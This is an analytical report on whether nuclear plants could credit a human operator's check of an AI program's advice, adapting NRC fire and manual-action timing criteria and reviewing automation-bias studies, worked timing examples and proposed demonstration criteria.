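The backup does not have to meet the quality standards for safety equipment, as long as it is good enough for the job. It can be a second digital system instead of a hardwired one if the same fault is unlikely to affect both systems. This flexibility lowers the cost of the backup but makes its independence harder to prove. Two products from different makers might contain the same purchased component, so the applicant has to trace what each one depends on.

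The fire criteria similarly say that operators should have other instruments if a fire could make two gauges give wrong readings at the same time. A fire analyst can trace cables through a room to find which instruments are at risk, but nobody knows in advance where a hidden software defect is, so the applicant has to assume that anything running the same software may fail together.

Separate displays do not ensure that operators will look at them. The NRC notes elsewhere in Chapter 18 that people in highly automated plants may have too little to do, and that inattention can make them act late or miss a task. An operator who has watched a protection system work correctly for years may be slow to suspect that it has failed. Simulator tests can only partly measure this, because crews in a test expect something to go wrong.

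### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The long loss of power that followed damaged the cores of three reactors. A year later the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for an indefinite loss of their permanent electrical power. The industry responded with FLEX, a set of strategies that use portable equipment such as pumps, generators and hoses.

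A plant first copes using its installed equipment, then switches to portable equipment stored on or near the site, and finally brings in help from elsewhere. Plans for the first two stages generally have to work with the minimum number of staff on site. Operators may have to clear debris, move a generator into place and connect it before the plant can no longer cope with installed equipment alone.

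The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016) includes a scheme for validating these actions that calls for stronger proof when less time is available. Similarly, the NRC reviews actions more closely when they have less than 30 minutes to spare. Both approaches make sense because a 20-minute error in an estimate may not matter if a crew has most of a day, but could be decisive if it has an hour.

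FLEX differs from a fire plan because nobody can list the damage in advance. Its strategies aim to restore cooling and other basic functions whatever caused their loss, so a demonstration can show that operators can connect a pump, but not that the road to it will be clear.

The strategies are largely independent of the systems they back up, since they assume that the plant has lost outside power, its emergency diesel generators and any alternate source of alternating current. They also assume that circuits fed from the station's batteries still work, so a flood that disabled those circuits too would leave operators with less working equipment than planned.

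### Comparison with the fire criteria

| | Fire (NUREG-1852) | Replacing an automatic action (1997 notice) | Backup for digital protection (Chapter 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Calculated, often with pessimistic assumptions | From the plant's safety analysis | Calculated, often with realistic assumptions |
| Time required | Measured in a demonstration | Analysis of human performance, or ANSI/ANS-58.8 | Estimated task by task, then measured |
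| Margin | No fixed amount; the licensee justifies it | Reviewers consider the time to recover from errors | No fixed amount; time to correct the slowest single error is acceptable |
| Demonstration | One crew, chosen at random | Evidence that crews can meet the times | All crews, on a full simulator |
| Closer review if | Time is short or the action is complex | The action matters more to risk (NUREG-1764) | Less than 30 minutes are left over, or the situation is complex |
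| Independence from the failed system | Equipment and instruments must survive the fire | Qualified instruments to diagnose the problem and confirm success | Displays and controls that the same fault is unlikely to affect |

Requiring tests of all crews would improve the fire criteria most, at least for complex actions, because the tests would reveal a slow or confused crew before the plant received credit for the action. The digital guidance could include the fire criteria's random selection of crews and ban on special preparation for repeat tests, since a crew that has rehearsed for a validation may be faster than the same crew two years later.

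## Whether more time helps people catch wrong machine advice

Suppose a plant relies on an operator to catch mistakes made by a control-room program that diagnoses faults and recommends procedures. The plant could add a time margin to this check, as it would for a manual action, but the extra time would help only if the operator used it to find the error.

If the program blames a stopped pump when a valve has closed, the operator's check can fail in three ways:

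- **Not checking.** The operator follows the advice without looking at anything else.
- **Checking and still agreeing.** The operator looks at the gauges but accepts the wrong diagnosis, perhaps because the readings fit both explanations.
- **Catching the error too late.** The operator recognizes the mistake when too little time is left to correct it.

A time margin directly addresses late detection. The other two failures count as wrong responses in human reliability analysis, and a margin reduces them only if haste causes them. Psychologists have tested this mostly with clinicians and members of the public, and seldom with nuclear operators.

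### People with and without a time limit

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumor cells. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

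The researchers looked for cases in which a person's first estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, but the second moved to the wrong side, where the program's estimate was. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7 percent. It happened in 19 of the 280 judgments made with the countdown and 19 of the 280 made without it.

By this measure, removing the countdown did not help, but it did make the mistakes smaller. In the 38 cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. People also relied more on the program when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

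With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction. Nobody repeated the task without the program, so some people may have crossed the threshold only because their estimates vary. The 7 percent is a share of all judgments, including those where the program was right, so it understates how often people who received wrong advice gave in to it. The experiment doesn't show whether people failed to check the advice or checked it and agreed. The averages near 0.5 suggest that many compromised between their own view and the program's.

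Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning questions that tempt them toward a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to get some questions wrong. In the first of three similar experiments, about half of its answers were wrong. In the second, 228 people had 30 seconds per question and 257 had no time limit.

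| | 30-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 67.4% | 80.3% |
| Regular users' correct answers when it was wrong | 12.1% | 20.4% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 32.6% | 46.9% |

People with unlimited time followed wrong advice about as often as people with 30 seconds. Without the limit, regular users' accuracy on questions where the advice was wrong was about 8 percentage points higher. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if time ran out. The extra time may also have helped those who rejected the advice work out the right answer. Even with unlimited time, regular users did much worse on these questions than people without the chatbot.

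A third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback instead of time limits. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. Payment and feedback together helped people reject wrong advice, which removing the time limit had not done. The experiment cannot show which of the two mattered more, and even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong advice.

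### Why the results on time conflict

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier study of pathologists, suggests that time pressure may change why people accept wrong advice. The pathologists tended to go along with the AI when its estimate was close to their own first estimate. Time pressure weakened this tendency but increased their overall reliance on the AI. The researchers proposed that hurried people accept advice whether or not it fits their own judgment. If so, extra time could reduce uncritical acceptance but still leave people open to advice that confirms their own mistakes.

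In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice. When the stakes were higher, participants took longer but tended to rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong. The researchers did not assign the decision times, so longer decisions may result from doubt as well as cause it, since someone who already suspects an error has a reason to keep looking.

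*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's recommendation, which is useful if the AI is right but harmful if it is wrong.

These findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A person can rely less on advice in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A safety check depends on how often people reject wrong advice, provided they do not also reject too much correct advice. The chatbot experiment gives the clearest evidence of how time affects this, and it found almost no benefit from removing the time limit.

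The pathology and chatbot experiments also allowed people more time without making them wait before accepting the advice. A forced delay might work differently, because people who have to wait anyway have less to gain by skipping the check. But they could spend the delay doing nothing.

### Requiring a judgment before the advice

Another approach is to make people reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. According to the reasoning in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who have already committed to a judgment should be less inclined to follow incorrect advice. It is also harder for them to skip the check, because they have to examine the evidence to give any answer.

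Making a judgment before seeing a machine's advice does not stop people from changing a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images and then saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. Those who switched to a wrong answer had examined the images themselves and still agreed with the AI. The figures do not show whether more time would have helped.

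The losses can be much larger when people see the advice from the start. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

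| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group lost almost 37 points, compared with fewer than 5 in the study that required a judgment first. The difference may not be due to the order, because the two studies also used different images, questions and participants. Dratsch and colleagues recorded only the final ratings, so it is unclear how many radiologists examined the mammogram closely before agreeing.

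Making a first judgment also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the recommendation before deciding. It also warns that slowing people down may have disadvantages when time is short. If operators must diagnose a fault themselves before seeing the program's answer, the time required must include that whole diagnosis, so the program provides a second opinion but saves little time.

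The method also fails if the operator and the program are wrong in the same way. An operator who wrongly identifies the pump as the cause and then sees the same diagnosis from the program will probably become more confident in it.

### When the advice is almost always right

No plant would install an aid that was wrong as often as the chatbot or the mammogram suggestions. A useful aid might be wrong once in 1,000 uses. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, says people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

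None of the experiments described above used errors nearly this rare, so they do not show how far detection would fall. Such an experiment would be difficult because, at a natural rate of one error in 1,000 cases, each participant would have to judge about 1,000 cases to produce a single result. People have more reason to be suspicious when errors are frequent, so the experiments may overstate how well people catch them.

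Rare errors are hard to catch. If the machine's advice is wrong once in 1,000 uses and each check takes 2 minutes, operators would spend about 33 hours checking for every error they could find. Skipping a check would almost always do no harm, and operators would learn this from experience, even on shifts with plenty of time.

Second, suppose the operators' check catches every error but also wrongly rejects 1 percent of the correct advice. In 1,000 uses, they would reject the one wrong recommendation and about 10 correct ones. An operator who has been wrong in about 10 of 11 objections may reasonably hesitate to object again. If half of the advice were wrong, the same check would produce 500 justified objections and only 5 mistaken ones.

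More time could help with the second problem if operators used it to get better evidence before objecting. It does little for the first because it gives them no reason to look.

Rare errors would also make feedback less effective than it was in Shaw and Nave's study. Participants there learned after every question whether they were right, and the chatbot was wrong often enough that they became cautious. Plant operators with a reliable aid would nearly always learn that following its advice had been correct.

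### Nuclear operators with decision aids

Nuclear researchers have mostly studied whether an aid helps when it works correctly. In the spring of 1991, operators at the Halden laboratory used a diagnostic program called DISKET on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that their diagnoses improved. In a later experiment, described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators used a program that helps identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The results suggested that the program improved performance and reduced mental effort.

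A good result with a working aid does not show that operators would notice a faulty one. If anything, operators have more reason to trust an aid the more it improves their diagnosis. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* points out that an aid could also overload operators by giving them another system to understand and check.

The best evidence in favor of licensed crews is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). It tested a theory, based on many earlier experiments, that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures on a full-scope nuclear simulator. They did not show the expected loss of performance after failures, and their situation awareness improved with more automation.

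This is a good reason not to assume that crews behave like people doing simple laboratory tasks. But coping with failed automation is different from rejecting advice that looks plausible. Studies of licensed crews also tend to be small, so they can miss real effects. *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (Converse, 1995) used eight teams of two operators, and Idaho National Laboratory tested an operator support system in two studies with three licensed crews. If all eight teams in such a study caught a wrong instruction, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate was at least 69 percent. If all three crews caught it, the figure would be 37 percent.

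There is some direct evidence that crews can overrule a computerized procedure. Roth and O'Hara watched crews from the Beznau plant in Switzerland train on a full-scope simulator with new alarms, displays and computerized emergency procedures. Their report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, describes cases in which crews correctly redirected the procedure system.

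How the crews divided the work may help explain this. The supervisor followed the computerized procedure while the other operators independently assessed the plant using alarms, graphic displays and the older instruments, so they could notice if the procedure did not fit the situation. Roth and O'Hara thought this could make crews more reliable, but only if they communicated well. With the new system, the supervisor no longer had to ask the others for readings, which removed one reason to talk. The cases show that crews can catch such problems, but not how often they miss them.

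How an aid fails also matters. Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, describe a pilot study of three failures:

- The system can no longer evaluate procedure steps automatically.
- It can no longer keep the crew's place in the procedure.
- It stops working completely.

A plant that has tested only a complete loss of the system has tested the easier case. The loss is obvious, so the crew's main problem is how quickly it can switch to another procedure, and extra time should help. If the system keeps running but evaluates a step wrongly, the error is harder to notice, and the crew may never use the extra time.

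Pan, Yang and colleagues studied interruptions, another cause of bad diagnoses, in people diagnosing faults on a nuclear simulation platform. Complex interruptions made diagnoses slower and less accurate than simple ones did, so the extra time people took did not make up for the disruption. A plant that looked only at diagnosis times might conclude that it needed a larger time margin, when fewer interruptions would help more.

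### When the display and the procedure mislead together

Operators usually check advice against a display or a procedure, so the check works only if those sources are clear and correct. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 59 events reported by Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025 and found interface problems in 42.6 percent of them, or about 25. The odds that operators had also departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high in these events as in the others.

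The researchers see errors in digital control rooms shifting from simple failures to follow rules to failures to reconcile what is on the display with what is assumed in the procedure. For example, a valve may have one name in the procedure and another on the screen, or two similar controls may be next to each other. In their simulator tasks, confusion about meaning accounted for 27.3 percent of the errors caused by the interface.

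The result is plausible but less certain than the figures suggest. The researchers say that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a departure from procedure, but their figure of 2.35 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40 percent of events without interface problems included a departure, that ratio would mean 61 percent of events with them did, an increase of about half. With only 59 events, a simple comparison would give a 95 percent confidence interval at least as wide as 0.8 to 6.6, which includes 1, or no effect. Event reports also leave out most of the mistakes that operators caught in time, so they cannot show how often a check works.

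Even so, these events show how someone can check wrong advice carefully and still agree with it. Suppose an aid tells an operator to close a valve, and a confusing label makes the wrong valve look like the right one. The operator compares the instruction with the screen and finds that they match. Spending five more minutes rereading the label would not reveal the mistake. As with gauges that share a faulty signal, the operator needs an independent source, such as a flow reading or a colleague at the valve.

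Time may matter more for its effect on stress. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 212 event reports from 2007 to 2021 to model what makes operators lose track of a plant's condition. Training quality and changes in stress had the most influence in the model. More time could make a crew less anxious but would not make up for poor training.

### Errors that become visible late

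Sometimes nothing looks wrong when the operator accepts the advice. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes an experiment at an air-separation plant, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. Researchers programmed an automatic controller to make wrong decisions at set times during three changes in the production rate. Two operators had to notice the errors and take over. The shortest delay between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds.

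According to the paper, a wrong decision takes a while to affect the plant. One of the two operators had learned the task from the controller and recognized its strange behavior sooner. The experiment was too small, with two people and three tasks, to show how long such delays usually are, but it measured late detection separately from the other two failures.

The researchers did not vary the time available, but a margin should help most with this kind of failure. Suppose a wrong command causes harm after 10 minutes, and operators need 7 minutes to reverse it. If they notice the error after 114 seconds, they have about 8 minutes left, which is enough, but if they notice it after 4 minutes, they have only 6 and will be too late. With 15 minutes available, they would succeed in both cases.

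Extra time before accepting the advice would not help operators catch an error if its signs appear only once the plant has begun to respond. They would need that time after the command. In slow industrial processes, it may therefore be more useful to ensure that operators can reverse a decision than to give them longer to make it.

### Students, clinicians and licensed crews

Few licensed operators are available for experiments, and the NRC notes that experiments with realistic scenarios are hard to control because crews can reach a good outcome in many ways. Researchers therefore often use students. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator, and with 30 more operators on an older type of simulator. The researchers had simplified the tasks so that students could do them. Students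 and operators on the touchscreen simulator reported similar workloads, and most physical measures, such as heart rate variability and brain activity, also did not differ significantly.

This supports using students to find out whether a display is tiring or confusing, but not to estimate how often operators catch wrong advice, because two people can work equally hard while only one knows that a reading is impossible. A task simple enough for students may also not draw on the knowledge an operator would use to spot the error.

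The medical studies suggest that experience helps only partly. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with them. In the model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted to data on pathology staff, people with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than people with less than 5 years. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an operator's confidence is not good evidence that their check will catch wrong advice.

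Like operators, clinicians are trained people who make consequential decisions from incomplete evidence. But the pathologists and radiologists worked alone on still images, whereas a nuclear crew watches a plant that changes over time, follows written procedures and can compare several instruments. These differences could help a crew catch errors. However, a crew in an emergency also has other tasks and cannot concentrate on one recommendation, which could make errors harder to catch.

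A second person does not necessarily help catch wrong advice from a machine. *Check the box!*, a study of automated advice in hiring, describes an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which crews followed faulty automation as readily as people working alone did. The Beznau cases seem to conflict with this result, perhaps because the operators there used different sources of information, while two pilots may watch the same display. Participants in the simulator experiment did better after the researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

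## What a case for crediting a human check would need

No regulator appears to have published criteria for crediting a person who checks an AI program's advice. The NRC's fire criteria are a reasonable starting point because they already cover whether someone can notice a problem, decide what to do and do it in time. The mapping, worked example and proposed criteria below extend those ideas to a case the NRC did not have in mind, and no regulator has endorsed this extension.

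### Translating the fire criteria

| Part of the case | Manual action after a fire | Check of a program's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Time available starts | At the cue, such as an alarm or a failed valve | When the advice appears |
| Time available ends | When harm occurs | When following the advice can no longer be undone |
| Time required | Diagnosing, traveling, acting, confirming | Reading, checking against independent information, deciding, acting otherwise, confirming |
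| Instruments | Undamaged by the fire | Unaffected by whatever misled the program |
| Procedure | Names the signs that call for the action | Names the readings that would contradict the advice |
| Staffing | Operators with no conflicting duties | Someone free to check whenever advice may appear |
| Training | The action, in protective gear | The diagnosis, without the program |
| Demonstration | A crew performs the action | A crew receives wrong advice without warning |

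The time available for a check can run out well before any harm occurs. Suppose a program wrongly advises operators to drain a tank whose water the plant will need in an hour. The time available ends when the tank no longer holds enough water, even if the hour isn't up.

Operators only have to control the program's error in time, so the time required does not include finding out why the program was wrong, which engineers can do later. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes controlling an error, which stops it from doing more harm, from explaining and correcting it.

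But an operator who rejects the advice still has to find the right action, which may mean making the diagnosis the program was supposed to provide. So Adelard thinks operators should be able, in a sense, to do the program's task themselves. A plant would then have to keep training people in a skill they use less and less, which would cancel some of the savings from the program.

Training must also teach people to check. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper about AI in nuclear safety reviews, gives a military example. In 2003, operators of the US Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified them as threats, killing three people. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the classifications, which training had not done enough to prevent.

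The staffing rule applies almost unchanged to human checks. If checking one piece of advice takes 6 minutes and the program gives ten pieces an hour during a disturbance, checking will occupy one person full time. A licensee that removed this position on the grounds that the program had reduced the workload could not also claim credit for that person's checks.

### An invented example

Suppose the flow of cooling water drops at minute 0 because a valve has closed. At minute 3, an AI program wrongly identifies the running pump as the cause and advises the crew to start the standby pump. Starting it does no harm but does not restore the flow. Unless someone reopens the valve, the loss of cooling will damage equipment at minute 20. The time available, from the advice to the damage, is therefore 17 minutes. All the times are invented.

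| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the advice | 1 | 1 |
| Check instruments the program does not use | 4 | 5 |
| Decide that the advice is wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Reopen the valve | 4 | 10 |
| Confirm that the flow has returned | 1 | 11 |

The NRC calls the first three steps diagnosis time and the last two implementation time. The five steps take 11 minutes, so the operator finishes at minute 14 and the check is feasible. If the licensee had to double the time, as the 2004 expert panel recommended for fires, the total would be 22 minutes and the check would fail.

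The check might still pass if the margin were the time needed to correct the slowest plausible error, a margin that the NRC accepts for manual backups to digital protection. If that error were opening the wrong valve, the operator would have to repeat the last two steps. That would take 5 minutes and bring the total to 16 minutes, one less than the time available.

The program's speed also matters. If it took 10 minutes instead of 3 to produce its diagnosis, only 10 minutes would remain, and the check would not even be feasible.

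An operator who follows the advice at first may still recover. If the flow has not returned once the standby pump is running, the operator needs 6 minutes to decide, reopen the valve and confirm the result, so they must notice the problem by minute 14. This recovery would not be possible if the advised action were irreversible.

### The chance that a check succeeds

The timeline assumes that the operator checks the advice and finds the error. The chance of a successful check is:

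P(checks) × P(detects the error, if checked) × P(acts in time, if detected)

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.99, the result is 0.71. Nobody has measured these values for nuclear operators. The table shows how the result changes if the plant improves one or more factors.

| Change | Checks | Detects | Acts in time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited time | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
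| Operators always check | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Better evidence for the check | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Always check, with better evidence | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The experiments with wrong advice found little sign that extra time improves the first two factors. A longer margin can therefore appreciably raise only the last factor, which is already close to 1.

The value of 0.99 is generous for the invented example. If 11 minutes is the median time and operators' times have a σ of 0.28, about 6 percent of them would take longer than 17 minutes, and the chance of success would be about 68 percent. Extending the time available to 22 minutes would satisfy the panel's factor of 2, the strictest timing rule anyone has proposed for fires. The chance of success would rise only to just under 72 percent, so the check would still fail more than one time in four.

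Even a check that succeeds 71 percent of the time is useful, because it cuts the number of wrong recommendations that lead to harm by a factor of about 3.5. A plant that calculates risk could take credit for that reduction. But the check could hardly count as reliable under NUREG-1852, which requires "a high success rate."

Bye (2026), writing from the Halden project in Norway, notes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94 percent correct answers, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. If a program is wrong 6 percent of the time and operators catch 71 percent of the errors, about 1.7 percent of its recommendations are both wrong and uncaught. To bring that rate down to one in a million, operators would have to miss no more than one error in 60,000. Limiting what the recommendations can affect would be far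 easier.

### Wrong advice sets off no alarm

A fire alarm alerts the crew to a problem, but wrong advice may look just like correct advice. Adelard warns that not every AI fault produces a visible symptom. A crew that knows it is being tested on wrong advice therefore has a warning it would not have in the plant.

A proposed criterion is that the demonstration should mix correct advice with wrong advice that the crew does not expect. The errors should be ones the program could really make, and some should be hard to spot.

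The choice of errors matters because the 0.8 in the formula is an average. Suppose half of the program's errors are obvious and operators always catch them, while the other half are plausible and operators catch 60 percent of them. The average is 80 percent, but a licensee that tested only obvious errors would report 100 percent.

Asking operators what they would do is no substitute for observing them do it. Stein describes a cockpit study in which pilots shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

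The test also has to count how often crews reject correct advice. Otherwise a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In a real emergency, such a crew might spend 6 minutes checking correct advice and then take the wrong action.

The main resource needed is simulator time. Supporting a success rate of 95 percent takes 59 successes in a row, as calculated earlier for manual actions. Suppose five crews each face 12 errors, 60 in all, and one recommendation in 20 is wrong. The crews would have to consider 1,200 recommendations. At 6 minutes for each correct one and 11 for each wrong one, this would take about 125 hours, or 25 hours per crew. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the total would be about 6,000 hours.

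A plant would therefore have to run the test with errors much more frequent than in service. As in the experiments, the result would probably overstate how well people catch rare errors, so the licensee should not claim the detection rate from the test for ordinary operation.

### The operator needs other evidence

An operator and a program that rely on the same faulty sensor will probably agree. An AI program may draw on hundreds of signals, which leaves the operator fewer independent signals to check it against.

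A proposed criterion is that, for each kind of advice, the licensee should identify at least one indication that would look different if the advice were wrong. That indication should not share a sensor, power supply or software with the program.

Neither the program's confidence score nor an explanation from the program would qualify. Adelard says that such scores do not correspond to the probability of being right and that nobody should rely on them during operation. Stein cites a study of clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and by 9.1 points when the advice came with an explanation. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

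A conventional calculation can be a better check. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants in an international exercise suggested comparing AI output with fixed rules or physics models. This would catch a faulty inference by the AI, but not a faulty sensor if the physics model used the same one, so the criterion has to cover the inputs as well as the calculation.

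Independent evidence can cost money for sensors, cables and displays, and it can also take time to get. In the invented example, suppose the only independent evidence is the position of the valve itself, and sending someone to look takes 5 minutes longer than reading the instruments. The total rises from 11 minutes to 16, leaving only 1 minute. Operators would be more likely to find the error but less likely to correct it in time.

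The criterion would rule out credit for some programs. Adelard notes that AI may offer the greatest benefits in tasks that neither people nor ordinary software can do, and that errors in those tasks are also likely to be harder to detect. Credit for a human check is therefore easiest to justify where people or ordinary software could do the program's task.

Adelard also suggests reversing the roles, so that the operator makes the decision and the AI raises an alert if it disagrees. This avoids the question of whether the operator will check, because they have to make a diagnosis anyway, but the program no longer saves any diagnosis time. Stein recommends a similar order for safety reviews, in which a qualified person forms a first judgment before seeing the AI's. He would require it only where the consequences of a missed error justify the expense, and the same limit would make sense in a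 control room.

### The program can change after the demonstration

A valve usually behaves the same from year to year, but a software supplier may update an AI program several times a year, and each version may make different mistakes. Adelard reports that even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, so almost any change to the training is likely to require complete revalidation. Changes elsewhere in the plant can also make the old test data unsuitable.

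A proposed criterion is that credit should apply only to the version of the program that crews tested. After an update, the licensee should repeat the demonstration unless it can show that the program's errors are no harder to detect than before.

If the full test takes 125 simulator hours, four updates a year would take 500. A plant could reduce this by accepting only one update a year, but it would then keep using a version with known faults for months. It could also run each new version on a stored set of cases and repeat the human test only if the new version made different kinds of errors. That would take fewer simulator hours, but the stored cases might not include the situations in which the new version fails.

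An update that makes the program more accurate can still invalidate the credit for the human check. Suppose the old version is wrong once in 100 uses and operators catch 71 percent of its errors, leaving 2.9 uncaught errors per 1,000 uses. The new version is wrong once in 1,000 uses, but operators come to trust it completely and catch none of its errors, leaving one uncaught error per 1,000 uses. The plant is safer than before, but a safety case that still counted the human check as a second layer of protection would be false, because all of the protection now comes from the program.

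Programs that keep learning during operation are a harder case because no fixed version exists to test. Adelard considers it usually infeasible to show that every change such a program might make would be safe.

### Checks are frequent and errors rare

Operators may never have to perform a particular manual action in a real fire, whereas they might check a program's advice every day and almost always find it correct. Stein warns that oversight at deployment may not predict oversight after two years of use, which is a reason not to base permanent credit on one successful demonstration.

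The proposed criterion is that the licensee should claim credit only for checks of advice that could lead to harm, test those checks regularly without warning, and give up the credit if the detection rate falls below the rate in its safety case.

If only 50 of every 1,000 recommendations could lead to harm, operators would have 95 percent fewer to check. The licensee would then have to show that the other 950 are harmless even when they are wrong. It could do so with an automatic limit that blocks any action outside a range known to be safe. Adelard points out that a narrower range is easier to monitor but gives up some of the benefits of using AI.

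A plant could also block a recommended action until the operator enters a reading from an independent instrument. This should make the check much harder to skip. But it would delay the action even when the recommendation is correct, and a tired operator might copy the number without considering what it means.

For monitoring, Stein proposes recording how often people accept or change the AI's output, how thoroughly they verify it, and how many deliberately inserted errors they find. Acceptance rates are easy to record, but a high rate could mean either that the program is good or that nobody is checking. Inserted errors can distinguish the two, although a small number of them will reveal only large changes in the detection rate. If operators' detection rate fell from 95 percent to 80 percent, a plant that ran 12 tests a year would have about a 27 percent chance of seeing no more than one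 miss, which would look normal.

Bye suggests giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert, which he calls a "wild idea." In a simulator, this is the test described above. In a working control room, operators who catch 71 percent of errors would follow 29 of every 100 planted errors, so the system would have to cancel each one before it affected the plant. Planted errors could also make operators reject more correct advice.

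### What nuclear regulators and laboratories have published

British regulators and their advisers have written most directly about people who supervise AI. Adelard considers it most realistic for nuclear plants to have a person mediate all of the AI's decisions, or the key ones. It also concludes that nobody can yet show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology, so the rest of the system has to tolerate their failures or detect and correct them. Operators could have to do much of that work, but Adelard says research is still needed on how to enable them to detect AI errors and what skills they need.

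ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes exercises in which regulators and companies worked through two proposed uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing British regulation. ONR stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position, and notes that few nuclear installations use AI in operation, particularly for safety-related functions. It suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate until plant staff understand the risks better.

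British law requires operators to reduce risk to as low a level as is reasonably practicable, whereas III.G.2 gives American plants a list of acceptable protections against fire. The British approach may leave more room for a useful but unreliable check as one of several measures, but operators would still have to show how much the check reduces risk.

The NRC's web page on the subject, updated on November 5, 2026, now uses the term "super intelligence" where the agency's earlier documents refer to AI. According to the page, a review of NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found the existing framework generally sufficient, though some areas might benefit from more guidance. The review identified 71 guides with possible gaps. One category, "implied manual actions," covers guides that assume a person will do a task that AI could do instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International.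 The NRC could revise such a guide to allow for AI without addressing how well a person can supervise it.

Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, told an NRC workshop that the staff had considered nine ways to develop guidance. They preferred options such as a universal AI guide or staff instructions over a new rule or no change. They recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring.

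*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025), presented at the same workshop, describes a mock review by the NRC and two national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory prepared an application for a program that diagnoses faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium, and Sandia National Laboratories supplied the method for evaluating it. The reviewers' criteria included the risk that users would misinterpret the program or trust it too much. The reviewers also asked how the plant would decide that the program needed recalibration. These questions overlap with the criteria proposed above, but the presentation did not set a required detection rate for users.

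The international exercise reported by Nuclear News involved the NRC, ONR and organizations from five other countries. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives its main conclusion, that explainable AI alone is not enough where the safety consequences are high and plants still need several layers of protection. This suggests regulators would be reluctant to accept a human check as the only defense against wrong advice.

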